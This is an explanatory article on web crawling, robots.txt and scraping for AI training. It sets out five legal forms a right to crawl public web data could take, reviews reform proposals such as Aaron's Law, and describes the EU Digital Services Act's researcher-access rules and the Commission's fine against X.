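# A Legal Right to Crawl the Public Web: Equal Crawler Access, Robots.txt and Scraping for AI Training

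## How crawlers collect web pages and what can stop them

A web crawler is a program that requests web pages automatically, usually by following links from one page to the next. In the early 1990s, developers used the first crawlers mainly to measure the size of the web and to index it for search. AI companies now also run crawlers to gather text for training language models and to look things up for users of those models. Scraping means automatically extracting and keeping data from web pages.

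The United States has no comprehensive statute on scraping. Site owners who object to it rely on copyright, contract, computer-crime and older common-law claims, which the law firm Ropes & Gray describes in a 2026 overview. Some scholars, search companies and open-web advocates want the law to protect the automated collection of public web data. Public data here means whatever a site sends to any visitor without a login or payment, though the exact boundary is disputed. Others want sites to treat all crawlers alike. By contrast, many 2026 bills would require crawlers to identify themselves.

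Suppose a new company wants an article from a news site. Anyone with a browser can read the article for free, but the only crawler the site allows is Google's. Whether the company can get the article, and what it may do with it afterwards, depends on several separate factors that are easily confused.

### The path of one request

A crawler starts from a seed, a list of addresses its operator already has. It fetches those pages and adds the links on them to a queue. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than 20% of the web, describes this routine in *What is a web crawler?* Because the queue could grow almost without end, operators rank it, giving priority to pages that many others link to or that many people visit. The crawler also returns to pages from time to time to pick up changes. Even search engines index only 40–70% of the internet, by some estimates that Cloudflare cites.

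When the article's address reaches the front of the queue, a crawler that follows the usual convention first fetches robots.txt, a file on the same site that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Under the standard for that file, *RFC 9309* by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, the crawler looks for rules under its own name and, if it finds none, follows the rules for crawlers in general. A site without the file is treated as open. The news site's file lets only Google's crawler fetch its pages, so any other crawler that follows the standard stops without requesting the article.

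A robots.txt file cannot physically prevent a crawler from requesting a page. With its request, the crawler sends a user-agent string, the name that a browser or crawler gives for itself. The standard recommends that this string contain the name the crawler looks for in robots.txt and describe the crawler's purpose. But the operator chooses the string, so a program can falsely call itself Googlebot or present itself as an ordinary copy of Chrome. Some operators therefore publish the network addresses their crawlers use, so that a site can check whether a request under a crawler's name came from one of the listed addresses. OpenAI publishes a list for each of its crawlers.

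The request then reaches any filter the site has placed in front of its server. OpenAI's advice to advertisers whose pages its crawlers can't reach lists robots.txt first and then bot-blocking services such as Cloudflare and Akamai, which is the order in which a crawler reaches them. The filter may refuse the request or set a test that people can pass but programs usually fail. If the request gets through, the server sends the page, and the crawler saves a copy and adds the new links to its queue.

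From then on, the site has no technical control over the copy. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) proposes a system of machine-readable access terms, but concedes that a protocol can only record what a crawler's operator promised to do with a page and cannot prevent the operator from training a model on it.

### Search index, training set, live answer

What the company does with its copy matters as much as how it got it.

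A crawler may be building a search index, in which case it records the words on a page and the page's address so that a search engine can match the page to later queries and send readers there. Cloudflare compares the index to a library's card catalogue, which is a fair comparison as long as the engine shows links. The site lets the crawler copy its pages and can expect visitors in return.

The copy may instead go into a training set, the text a developer uses to build a language model. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make it better at producing text. The article is one of a great many pages that affect those numbers, and nothing in the process sends readers back to the news site.

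The third use is live retrieval, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. When a person asks an AI assistant a question, the system runs a search or opens a page, and the model uses the retrieved text to compose its answer. OpenAI's crawlers for search and training follow robots.txt, but because a user's question triggers these live fetches, the company warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to them.

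Copyright law offers grounds for treating these uses differently. According to Ropes & Gray, the US Copyright Office considers that assembling a training set involves reproducing works, as does live retrieval when the system copies a page to improve its answer. American courts then ask whether the copying was fair use, which depends partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. On both points, the facts are different for an index that sends readers to an article than for an answer that makes the visit unnecessary.

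Some crawlers collect pages for more than one use. In *Your site, your rules*, the July 2026 announcement of Cloudflare's new controls, Lee and Becker urge operators to run separate crawlers for search, for training and for acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI gives its search and training crawlers separate names, but if a site admits both, OpenAI may use one fetch for both purposes. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, is a mixed-purpose crawler, whose fetches serve several uses at once. The UK's competition authority found that Google also uses pages crawled for general search in its generative AI features, according to a passage quoted in Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*. So when the news site admits Googlebot for the sake of its search ranking, it also supplies pages for those features.

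### What stands in the way

The new company faces six obstacles to using the article lawfully. Robots.txt is a request, technical blocking restricts access directly, and terms of service, computer-trespass law, copyright and data protection are legal rules.

The robots.txt standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises sites that need to control access to use passwords or similar measures. A crawler's operator can ignore the file without bypassing a technical barrier. Some legal scholars argue that doing so could still create liability in contract or tort.

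**Terms of service** are the conditions a site publishes for its use, and many forbid automated collection. They bind as a contract, so the site has to show that the crawler's operator agreed to them. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a button, but are reluctant to enforce terms that sit behind a link unless the visitor had notice of them. A crawler that loads an open article doesn't click to accept anything, so the site has to argue that the company running it knew about the terms.

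**Technical blocking.** The site, or a service it hires, tries to recognise automated visitors and refuse them. Blocking is the only one of the six methods that stops a request as it is made, but it makes mistakes in both directions. Programs that imitate human browsing get through, and *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study which found that detection systems made errors on 7–15% of real traffic. Blocking can also have legal force, because the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

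**Computer-trespass law.** The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization". In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a federal appeals court concluded that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the statute, but LinkedIn later won on its contract claim. An older doctrine, trespass to chattels, treats the server as personal property and requires the site to show that the crawler damaged or impaired the server.

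Copyright protects the news site's article, but not the bare facts in it. Saving a copy reproduces the article, so the company needs permission or an exception such as fair use. The company may therefore be free to open the page but have no right to keep the text.

**Data protection.** A company that scrapes articles in bulk collects a lot of personal information about the people named in them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act put duties on organisations that collect and use such information. A publisher's consent to crawling does not remove those duties, because they protect the people in the articles.

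### Why the question became urgent

Training a language model takes far more text than researchers could compile by hand, and crawling is one of the main ways to get it. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report Cloudflare's figures for crawlers whose purpose the company can identify. Training accounted for 52% of these crawlers' requests in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Mixed-purpose crawlers made more than 36%, and crawling for search alone made up a small and shrinking share.

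Automated traffic as a whole has also passed human traffic, although the exact date is uncertain. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* puts bots at more than 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. Cloudflare reported 57.5% for June 2026. Chowdhury points out that the two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Imperva counts all requests to its customers, including those that one program makes to another through an interface built for software, while Cloudflare counts only requests for web pages. Osmonbekov reports that Cloudflare dates the crossover to June 2026, but this is hard to reconcile with Cloudflare's own review of 2025. According to the trade site PPC Land, that review found that humans made only 43.5% of page requests.

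AI crawling is still a minority of automated traffic, but it is the fastest-growing part and the part that site owners resent most. In the same review, Cloudflare (2025) attributed 47.9% of page requests to bots with no AI purpose, 4.5% to Googlebot and 4.2% to other AI bots. A later count by the firm 51Degrees put AI bots at 13% of all web traffic, and their visits rose by more than 60% in twelve months (Benjamin, 2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports that the security company HUMAN Security found AI-driven traffic nearly tripled over 2025, while human traffic grew by about 3%.

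Site owners resent AI crawling mainly because it sends them few readers, and only partly because the extra requests burden their servers. For decades they put up with crawlers because search engines sent them readers. Cloudflare publishes a ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred. In mid-2026 it was near five to one for Google, near 190 for Perplexity, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and, by July, just below 2,000 for Anthropic. Anthropic's figure had been roughly 70,900 in one week of June 2025, so the ratio can change greatly in a year. Chowdhury, who collects these numbers, warns that visits from phone apps often go uncounted, which makes the imbalance look worse than it is, and that Cloudflare also sells a remedy for it.

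Independent evidence on search is consistent with this. When Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, users clicked an ordinary result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without one. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and people may well click less often when they ask the kinds of questions that tend to produce a summary.

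Sites have responded by using robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. The researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 domains behind three large training datasets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text covered by these restrictions rose from almost none to more than 5% across the datasets, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained sites. Most owners still seem to want to appear in search. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that by September 2026, 17% of the sites on Cloudflare's network blocked AI training and under 1% refused search.

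Restrictions aimed at AI companies also affect other crawlers. Robots.txt identifies crawlers by name and has no standard way to admit archives in general while refusing commercial training. A site that shuts out every name it does not recognise therefore shuts out archives and academic projects along with AI developers. In *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*, Longpre adds that journalists' investigations, security monitoring and accessibility tools also depend on crawling, and expects more logins, paywalls and access tolls if the conflict continues on its current course. These restrictions can also block the new company in the example, even if it only wants to build a search engine.

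The newcomer also faces a rival whose crawler the site cannot easily refuse. Lee and Becker argue that an established search provider gains an unfair advantage by using one crawler for both search and training, which gives newcomers a reason to be evasive to catch up. Cloudflare planned to address this from 15 September 2026 by applying a customer's refusal of training to mixed-purpose crawlers as well, including Googlebot, but it dropped the plan. Rijo reports that, for those crawlers, a refusal of training now becomes a line in robots.txt, which Microsoft plans for Bing to honour from early 2027. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the arrangement as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. The news site can still block a newcomer's training crawler outright, but it can only ask Google not to train on its pages unless it is willing to disappear from Google's search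 results.

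## Five different things a right to access public web data could mean

If Congress gave the new company "a right to access public web data", the news site might have to send it the article, or might only lose one of its grounds for suing. People use the phrase to mean either. After a federal appeals court sided with the data company hiQ against LinkedIn, journalists shortened the ruling to "web scraping is legal", and many readers concluded that Americans have an affirmative right to scrape public data. A guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Hello, You've Been Referred Here Because You're Wrong About Web Scraping Laws* (2022), calls this "a very dangerous misreading" and adds that the litigation effectively drove hiQ out of business.

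A right to access could take at least five forms. A liability shield or a contract override takes a legal claim away from the site's operator. A duty to serve or an equal-access duty requires the operator to open the site's pages. A permission to copy binds the copyright owner, who may not be the operator. The sample clause for each form is illustrative and does not come from a bill.

### Liability shield

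A liability shield is a rule that collecting public web data is not computer trespass.

> *Illustration:* Collecting public web data is not access without authorization under any federal or state computer-trespass law.

Under a shield, the new company can request the article in defiance of robots.txt without committing a computer crime or facing a trespass suit from the news site, but the site can still refuse to send it. Kadri (2021), in *Digital Gatekeepers*, explains the idea with an example from the legal theorist Lawrence Solum. A landowner can keep people out with a fence, the law of trespass, or both. The law often backs up the fence, but a legislature doesn't have to make it do so. The site's ability to refuse requests is like the fence, and a shield leaves it in place.

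The site would keep its copyright, contract and anti-circumvention claims. If the shield were written only into the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the site could also still sue under the computer-trespass laws that all fifty states have. It could still sue for trespass to chattels too, a claim the court in hiQ's case expressly left open.

Site operators have a serious complaint about shields. The CircleID opinion post *The hiQ Decision Legalized Infrastructure Theft* objects that the law now treats a bot extracting ten million records like a person reading one page, and that operators can do little except block addresses while scrapers switch to new ones. The post exaggerates in saying that operators have no legal recourse, given the claims that survive. But its point about volume is fair, and a drafter could address it by protecting only collection that doesn't impair the site.

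### Contract override

A contract override makes terms of service unenforceable so far as they forbid a protected kind of collection.

For example, a law could make a term of service unenforceable to the extent that it forbids collecting public web data at a rate that does not impair the website.

Here too the site doesn't have to serve the company, but it can no longer sue the company for violating its published conditions. A shield, by contrast, leaves contract claims intact, as supporters of shields admit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, drafted a shield in January 2013 and noted that evading simple blocks "may, and likely will, remain a breach of contract". With only a shield, the new company would no longer have to worry about prosecutors but could still face an injunction.

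Deciding which kinds of collection to protect is hard. An override for every kind would void the terms many publishers want, which allow search indexing but refuse AI training. A legislature could instead limit the override to certain purposes, certain collectors or bare facts. Under each limit, the company would have to prove something different in court.

### Duty to serve

Under a duty to serve, a site must let a qualifying crawler in.

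For example, a law could require public website operators to answer page requests from any registered crawler that identifies itself and keeps to a reasonable rate.

Under this version of the right, the new company has grounds to complain if the site doesn't send it the article. The site has to let the company's crawler through its bot filter and pay for the bandwidth, even if it gets nothing in return.

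The legal scholar and computer scientist Haewon Chung comes close to proposing this in *Reusability of Publicly Accessible User Data on Platform Websites*. Chung argues that if a bot enters the public parts of a platform politely, at roughly a person's browsing speed (two to five seconds between requests) and without overloading the servers, "platforms should grant access". Chung cites the American telephone network as precedent. In 1956 a court held that AT&T could not ban the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that fitted over the receiver to keep a conversation private, because nothing showed that it harmed the system. The Federal Communications Commission ruled similarly in 1968 on a device that connected two-way radios to the network, and fax machines and modems followed.

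The comparison suits a dominant social network better than a news site. AT&T controlled the network that every inventor had to use, whereas a reader turned away by one newspaper can often find the same facts in another. Chung's argument is also narrower than the illustration, since it covers factual data that users post on platforms, such as profiles and locations, but not articles that a publisher paid someone to write.

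### Equal-access duty

An equal-access duty requires a site to give comparable crawlers the same access, whoever runs them. Advocates of "crawl neutrality" for search engines want this kind of rule.

For example, a website operator that lets one crawler access a page would have to let any other crawler with a comparable purpose and behavior access it on the same terms.

A site's obligation depends on the access it already gives others. The news site admits Google, so it would have to admit the new company. It could also comply by blocking Google, though few publishers could do without its traffic. A site that blocked every crawler would not have to admit the company.

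Most disputes would be about the word "comparable". If the company runs a search engine, the comparison with Googlebot is easy. If it trains a language model, the company will point out that Google also uses pages crawled for search in its AI features. The site's owner will answer that it admitted Googlebot for search and only tolerates the AI use. If the legislature doesn't define the word, a judge will have to decide.

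The duty would also forbid sites from refusing crawlers for sensible commercial reasons. Chung observes that sites are reluctant to admit outsiders who offer no business advantage. This is ordinary bargaining for a site, but it may prevent a newcomer that has no users to send yet from ever attracting them.

### Permission to copy

A permission to copy is a copyright exception, or a licence set by statute, that allows copying for a purpose such as AI training.

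> *Illustration:* Copying a lawfully accessed work in order to analyse it or to train a model does not infringe copyright.

This rule binds the copyright owner, who loses an infringement claim. The publisher may own the copyright in the article, while a freelance photographer may own the copyright in the picture beside it. The company may keep and use what it has obtained, but the rule gives it no way to obtain material if the site blocks its crawler. Chung makes this objection to Britain's 2014 exception for text and data analysis in non-commercial research. The exception covers only works to which the researcher already has lawful access, so Chung reads it as still requiring scrapers to ask the site first.

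The five forms therefore depend on one another. A company given access under an equal-access duty can read the article lawfully but may still infringe copyright by saving it. A permission to copy may fail without a contract override because, as Chung warns, scrapers who waive fair use in a binding contract can't rely on it afterwards.

### What reformers have proposed

Most reformers have asked for protection from legal action. The best-known proposal, Aaron's Law, had little to do with commercial crawling. It was named after Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist who downloaded a large part of JSTOR, an archive of academic articles, through the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors charged him under the CFAA, and he killed himself in January 2013 while facing up to 35 years in prison. Senator Ron Wyden and Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Jim Sensenbrenner then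 introduced the bill.

The U.S. Senate bill *Aaron's Law Act of 2013* would have deleted the offence of exceeding authorized access and defined "access without authorization" for the first time. The term would have meant obtaining information that a person lacked authorization to obtain, by "knowingly circumventing one or more technological or physical measures" designed to keep unauthorized people out. Breaking a site's terms would no longer have been enough to commit the offence. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary of Aaron's Law*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, gives passwords, cryptography and locked office doors as examples of such measures, and notes that copyright law would continue to apply.

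A crawler that loads an open page circumvents nothing, so the bill would have worked as a liability shield without mentioning scraping. Its effect is less clear once the news site starts blocking. If the site refuses requests from the new company's network address and the company switches to another, that might count as circumvention, because an address block is a technological measure designed to keep somebody out. Falsely identifying the crawler as Googlebot might also qualify, because the sponsors meant the offence to cover people who get past a barrier by deception, and gave phishing as their example.

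EFF wanted to close this gap. Its draft exempted anyone who circumvents a measure "that does not effectively control access", and its explanation gave address blocking as an example. EFF also said that changing one's network address or user-agent string should not be a crime, though it was thinking more of journalists hiding an investigation and shoppers looking for a better price than of companies copying the web.

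In *Aaron's Law* (2014), Murfin objected to the bill's whole approach. Murfin thought barriers were a poor guide to harm and that a better statute would address the harm itself, whether or not anyone broke a contract or got past code. The think tank TechFreedom likewise wanted to punish unauthorized access only where it causes actual damage. Under such a rule, the new company could evade the news site's block and be safe from prosecution if its visits did no damage, but the parties would have to argue about what counts as damage. Slowing the server would surely count. Lost subscription or licensing income might also count, and if the crawler belongs to an AI developer, that loss could be larger than the harm from a slower server.

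The Senate bill and a later House version both died in committee (LegiScan, *US SB1196*, 2013; *US HB1918*, 2015).

*The Legality of Web Scraping* (Macapinlac, 2019) proposed a shield specifically for scraping. It argues that hacking depends on secrecy, because a hacker gets something they were not supposed to have. Everyone is supposed to have public information, so nobody can hack it. Macapinlac says the proposed amendment to the CFAA would "legalize the web scraping of publicly available websites", but it couldn't do that on its own, since the news site would still have its claims under copyright or contract.

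Zamora (2019), in *Making Room For Big Data*, went further. The abstract describes a legal protection that would set "a comprehensive limitation on web scraping litigation". Zamora proposes it after working through the CFAA, copyright, trespass to chattels and breach of contract, and bases it on free speech, competition and public policy. It looks like a broad shield combined with a contract override. If so, the new company could defend itself against most claims the news site might file, but the site could still block it. The subtitle's phrase, "an Affirmative Right to Access Publicly Available Information Online", sounds like a duty to serve, so it is an odd name for a right that operates only as a defence.

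Kadri proposes the most complete programme, with three parts that are meant to work only together. First, Congress would create a liability shield by declaring that the CFAA doesn't apply to websites open to the general public.

It would then make large platforms work with rival services. Kadri starts from the ACCESS Act, a 2019 bill covering platforms with 100 million monthly users. These platforms would have to maintain interfaces that let users move their data, and to deal with outside services that users choose to manage their accounts. Those services would register with the Federal Trade Commission. A platform could exclude a service only for repeatedly facilitating fraud or malicious activity, and could charge reasonable fees for heavy use. A duty to serve like this one has to specify who qualifies, when the platform may refuse and who pays. Kadri would also have the interoperability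 law displace other laws that platforms could use against these services, including trespass to chattels. The new company would gain nothing from this part, because a news site isn't a platform of that size and no user has asked the company to fetch anything.

The third part of Kadri's proposal would set new limits on how companies gather and use public data, because the first two parts would make gathering easier. Clearview AI shows the danger. It collected more than three billion photos from sites such as Facebook and YouTube and sold face recognition to hundreds of companies and police departments. The photos were on public pages, and the harm came from combining them. Kadri wants rules that target specific harms from collection and use, apply to how platforms handle their own users' data, and are light enough for smaller companies to follow. Under this proposal, the new company could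 fetch the article without fear of the CFAA but might not be free to build profiles of the people named in it.

Kadri doubted that a shield would push sites behind logins, because they would lose users and the income from those users' data. That was a sensible view of social networks in 2021, but it has held up less well than the rest of Kadri's essay, because publishers whose pages now feed AI answers earn less from staying open than they did.

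Sorted by form, the proposals bunch up on the left:

| Proposal | Liability shield | Contract override | Duty to serve | Equal-access duty | Permission to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron's Law | Yes, until the collector circumvents a barrier | No | No | No | No |
| EFF | Yes, even past weak barriers | No | No | No | No |
| Macapinlac | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Zamora | Yes | Apparently | No | No | Unclear |
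| Kadri | Yes | For interoperability only | Large platforms only | No | No |
| Chung | Implied | Implied | Polite bots collecting user data on platforms | No | Temporary copies made to extract facts |

No bill in Congress from 2025 or 2026 appears to grant a general right to collect public web data in any of the five forms, although an obscure one could exist. Bills with the opposite aim are easy to find. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one that would let copyright owners use subpoenas to learn which of their works were used to train a model. In July 2026, Representative Laurel Lee introduced the *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which targets crawlers that disguise what they are.

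### Where "public" ends

Nearly all these proposals protect only public data, so their value depends on how "public" is defined. *The Great Scrape*, an article in the *California Law Review*, calls publicly available information a "vague and protean idea" and criticizes scrapers for treating all of it as free for the taking. *Unfair Collection*, in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that privacy statutes such as California's exempt publicly available personal information, so a broad definition would give scrapers a right to more data and also remove privacy protection from more of it.

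On the simple definition, data is public if any visitor can see it without logging in or paying. Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016) proposes a related test for the CFAA, under which access is unauthorized when the owner requires authentication, such as a password, and the person getting in is neither the authenticated user nor that user's agent. The appeals court in hiQ's case used looser language. *What is a Security Mechanism?* (2019) quotes the court's view that access is probably lawful where a network "generally permits public access to its data". According to the law firm Troutman, the court thought a site could mark information as private with "a permission requirement of some sort". These tests give the same answer for the article in the example, which anyone with a browser can read, but different answers in harder cases.

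**A free page behind a CAPTCHA.** Anyone who solves a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that some bot filters set, can open the page. Solving it doesn't establish who they are, so the page is still public under Kerr's test, though a court could call the puzzle a permission requirement "of some sort". Under the simple definition, the answer depends on whether "any visitor" includes programs. If it does, no page with a working bot filter is public, and a site could remove the shield by installing one. The new company would then be protected only on sites that weren't trying to stop it. A broader shield has to define a page as public if any *person* can open it, and specify separately whether a crawler may get past the filter.

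Many newspapers use a **metered paywall**, which allows a few free articles a month and then asks for payment. They keep count with cookies or network addresses, so a crawler that discards its cookies may look like a new reader on every visit. Any article can be read as part of the free allowance, but nobody is offered the whole archive for free. TechFreedom considered a reader who switches devices or changes network address to get past the limit, and placed this in a middle category where criminal penalties may be excessive "but there is room for debate". Kerr doesn't think cookies or address blocks are enough to close an otherwise open page. The simple definition most naturally means that the new company may take only its free allowance as public data. A drafter who wants that result should state it explicitly, because a test applied page by page would open the entire archive.

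The simple definition excludes **pages shown only to logged-in users**, but Kerr and Kadri would sometimes count them as public. Kerr makes an exception for sites that give an account to anyone who asks, and Kadri extends it to accounts that anyone can buy. Kadri's example is SSRN, a repository of academic papers that prompts readers to log in, probably to disrupt automated downloads. Anyone can open an account, and Kadri sees no reason why reading a paper there should expose a person to prison or a lawsuit. The argument is persuasive as a limit on criminal law but much less persuasive as a definition for the other four forms, because a duty to serve on the same terms would oblige social networks to give crawlers whatever any member can see. People often post differently when they think only members are looking. "Public" may therefore need a wider meaning in a liability shield than in a duty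 to serve.

**A page open to Google's crawler and closed to others.** The news site's article is public because people can read it freely, even though the site blocks other crawlers. If the site instead charges readers but sends Googlebot the full text so that the article appears in searches, the article isn't public under the simple definition, because it isn't open to "any visitor". A shield limited to public data wouldn't protect the new company, and a crawler that got the text by calling itself Googlebot would be using the kind of deception that the sponsors of Aaron's Law wanted to keep illegal. An equal-access duty could still cover the page if it required the site to give other crawlers what it gives Google, rather than what it gives the public. The company would then be entitled to an article that ordinary readers have to pay for.

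## Access rights limited to researchers, journalists and archives

The European Union already gives some researchers a right to collect public data. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online services, requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to their public data for research on risks those services create in the EU. This duty overrides contract terms that forbid such access, but only a small group of data collectors qualifies. Americans have sought a similar right for journalists and researchers since at least 2018, so far without success.

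### Who owes access, and to whom

The duty applies to services that the European Commission has designated as "very large", which means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include X, YouTube, Instagram and Google Search. The duty does not cover sites run by news publishers, companies, governments and political parties, as the legal scholar Daphne Keller explains in Verfassungsblog's *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (2025).

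Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and show that the project needs the data. They may use it only for research that helps detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, public security or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X for breaking the article, settled two disputes about these conditions by finding that researchers don't have to belong to an institution and don't have to be in the EU as long as they study risks there.

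The article does not help the new company in the running example. It does not require the news site to give anyone access, and the company's commercial interest would disqualify it anyway. A university team would have no right of access to the news site either, but it could collect Google's public results pages to study how AI summaries present political news, because the article does require Google Search to give access.

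### What counts as publicly accessible

The DSA doesn't define "publicly accessible". Keller argues for a broad reading in a second post, *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). In 2023 X temporarily hid all posts from anyone who wasn't logged in, although anybody could still open an account. If "publicly accessible" meant viewable without logging in, that change would have put every post out of researchers' reach. Keller thinks platforms should not have that power over posts that their users meant to be public.

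"Private" Facebook groups are a harder case, since the largest have millions of members. Keller prefers not to exclude them by definition, and to rely instead on the rule that researchers may take only what is necessary and proportionate. Someone studying healthcare fraud, for example, might scrape a group for cancer patients but discard anything that identifies the members. Similarly, Keller would have researchers plan for users later deleting their posts. Posts that the platform removed would generally stay available, because studies of content moderation depend on them.

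This definition is broader than the ones in most of the general proposals, but it is easier to accept here because each researcher has to justify the data they take. Keller concedes that courts or regulators could still choose a narrower one.

### Scraping or an official interface

The article never mentions scraping. Platforms have reasons to prefer an application programming interface (API), through which approved programs request structured data, because it lets them control what researchers receive. That data can be hard to trust. Keller reports that scraping showed a supposedly representative sample from TikTok's research API to be dominated by videos uploaded on Saturdays. Other researchers found that the API left out TikTok's own videos and Taylor Swift's. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) proposes explicit permission to scrape, partly so that researchers can check the data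 that platforms supply.

In the decision against X, the European Commission concluded that the article covers both methods. It relied on a recital, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, under which platforms "should not prevent" eligible researchers from using public data. On this reading, a platform must provide access and may not forbid researchers in its terms of service from collecting the data themselves. X had offered to let researchers scrape if they got its agreement first. The Commission rejected that as well, because researchers can collect public data without X's help and the extra step only delays them.

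The Commission allowed platforms more freedom to use technical barriers. X may still run checks to identify scrapers who are not qualified researchers. This concession is sensible, but a bot filter works from network addresses and request patterns, which don't show whether the person scraping is independent of commercial interests.

### The case against X

Before Elon Musk bought it, Twitter gave academics free access to up to 10 million posts a month. X ended that programme in spring 2023, shortly before the DSA began to apply to it in August. Researchers could then pay $100 a month for 10,000 posts, which the Commission considered too few for meaningful research, or $5,000 a month for the next tier. The change halted or ended more than a hundred documented research projects between April and November 2023.

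X opened an application form for researchers in November 2023 and approved nobody until late January 2024. By May it had approved 4.7% of the applications it had decided. Most of the counts are blacked out in the copy of the European Commission's decision that a US House committee released in January 2026, but a footnote gives 243 rejections, which implies about twelve approvals. X sent 123 of the rejected applicants the same sentence, saying that their proposed use didn't appear to be solely for research on systemic risks in the EU. Marsh and Seiling, who work on data access for researchers, note in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026) that X told the Commission that only three employees handled the applications, all part-time.

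The Commission found that X had broken Article 40(12) continuously since August 2023, first by charging researchers for access without offering a free alternative and then by running a defective application process. X's terms also banned scraping throughout this period. The Commission fined X €40 million for the Article 40(12) breach, and penalties for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive brought the total to €120 million. This was the first decision of its kind under the DSA.

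X has since promised to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. The Commission accepted this action plan on 16 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators had called the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak audit arrangements, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

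X and Musk are asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The United States applied to intervene on their side on 24 September 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), it mainly disputes whom the Commission may hold liable, in particular Musk personally and American companies with no part in running X. The Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X after the US backs*, 2026). If the court annulled the decision only because the Commission had fined the wrong parties, the question of scraping would remain open.

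Platforms other than X have also faced Commission action under the article. AliExpress gave the Commission binding commitments that cover scraping, and the Commission opened proceedings against Temu over terms that prohibited scraping. By October 2025 it had also issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok, which are accusations that the companies can answer. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) cites evaluations from 2026 in which platforms were still delaying or refusing requests.

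### Who decides who is a researcher

Under Article 40(12), the platform makes the first decision on access through its official interface. Researchers apply directly to the company they want to study, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access* by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. National regulators vet academics' applications for platforms' internal data under a separate provision, Article 40(4), but they do not vet applications under Article 40(12). The Commission watches for systemic failures but does not review individual refusals, and Marsh and Seiling say it is still unclear how a researcher should challenge one.

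Scrapers can decide for themselves whether they qualify, at their own risk. If the platform blocks them, they will have to contact it and show that they meet the conditions. The platform might then exempt their network address from the block.

A commercial laboratory's research arm would probably not qualify. If an AI company's safety team wanted to study election disinformation on X, the topic would fit, but the team would struggle to show that it was independent of commercial interests, because its employer sells AI models and could profit from the data. A university group with a grant from the same company has a better claim. The DSA requires researchers to disclose their funding, which suggests that outside money does not always disqualify them.

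Data collected under the article may not be used to train a commercial model. The European Commission gave "training a commercial AI" as an example of a secondary purpose that the word "solely" rules out. Training a classifier to find coordinated fake accounts looks permissible if the classifier is a tool of the research. The position is less clear if the researchers then publish the classifier and a company builds it into a product because, as Marsh and Seiling point out, nobody has settled how far a project's outputs, as well as its data, must serve the study of systemic risk.

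Journalists and archives fit the article's conditions less well than academics do. A reporter at a non-profit newsroom could plausibly meet them, but one at a commercial newspaper would have to argue that the reporting is independent of the paper's business. Archives have a more basic difficulty because they save pages before anyone knows which ones will matter, whereas the article requires a researcher to show that particular data are necessary for a particular project.

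### The American safe harbour

The best-known American proposal would have covered journalists explicitly. In August 2018 the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, wrote to Facebook on behalf of journalists and researchers. Facebook's terms prohibited automated collection and accounts under false names, which investigators use to find out what the platform shows different people. The institute asked Facebook to add a safe harbour to those terms for projects that aimed to inform the public about matters of public concern and took reasonable steps to protect users' privacy.

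Facebook did not adopt it. In 2021 the company disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising. The researchers relied on volunteers who had installed a browser extension that recorded the ads Facebook showed them.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which a bipartisan group of senators introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have protected researchers from liability for automatically collecting public platform data if they followed privacy safeguards. The National Science Foundation would have reviewed projects that used platforms' internal data. Congress did not pass the bill, and no federal safe harbour for this kind of research appears to have become law since.

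American researchers therefore still depend on companies' tolerance. Keller writes that a single cease-and-desist letter may force them to abandon a project midway, and that the uncertainty often stops universities from approving one. After the Center for Countering Digital Hate used scraped data to document hate speech on X, the platform sued it for millions of dollars under contract and anti-hacking laws. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, and X appealed.

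### Whether a narrow right is enough

The argument for a narrow right is that it protects work of high public value while placing little burden on the sites. Independent data collection can show when a company's disclosures are wrong. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a study in which French researchers compared the ads that a sample of users had seen on X with the company's official archive, and found that the archive contained only 58% of those ads.

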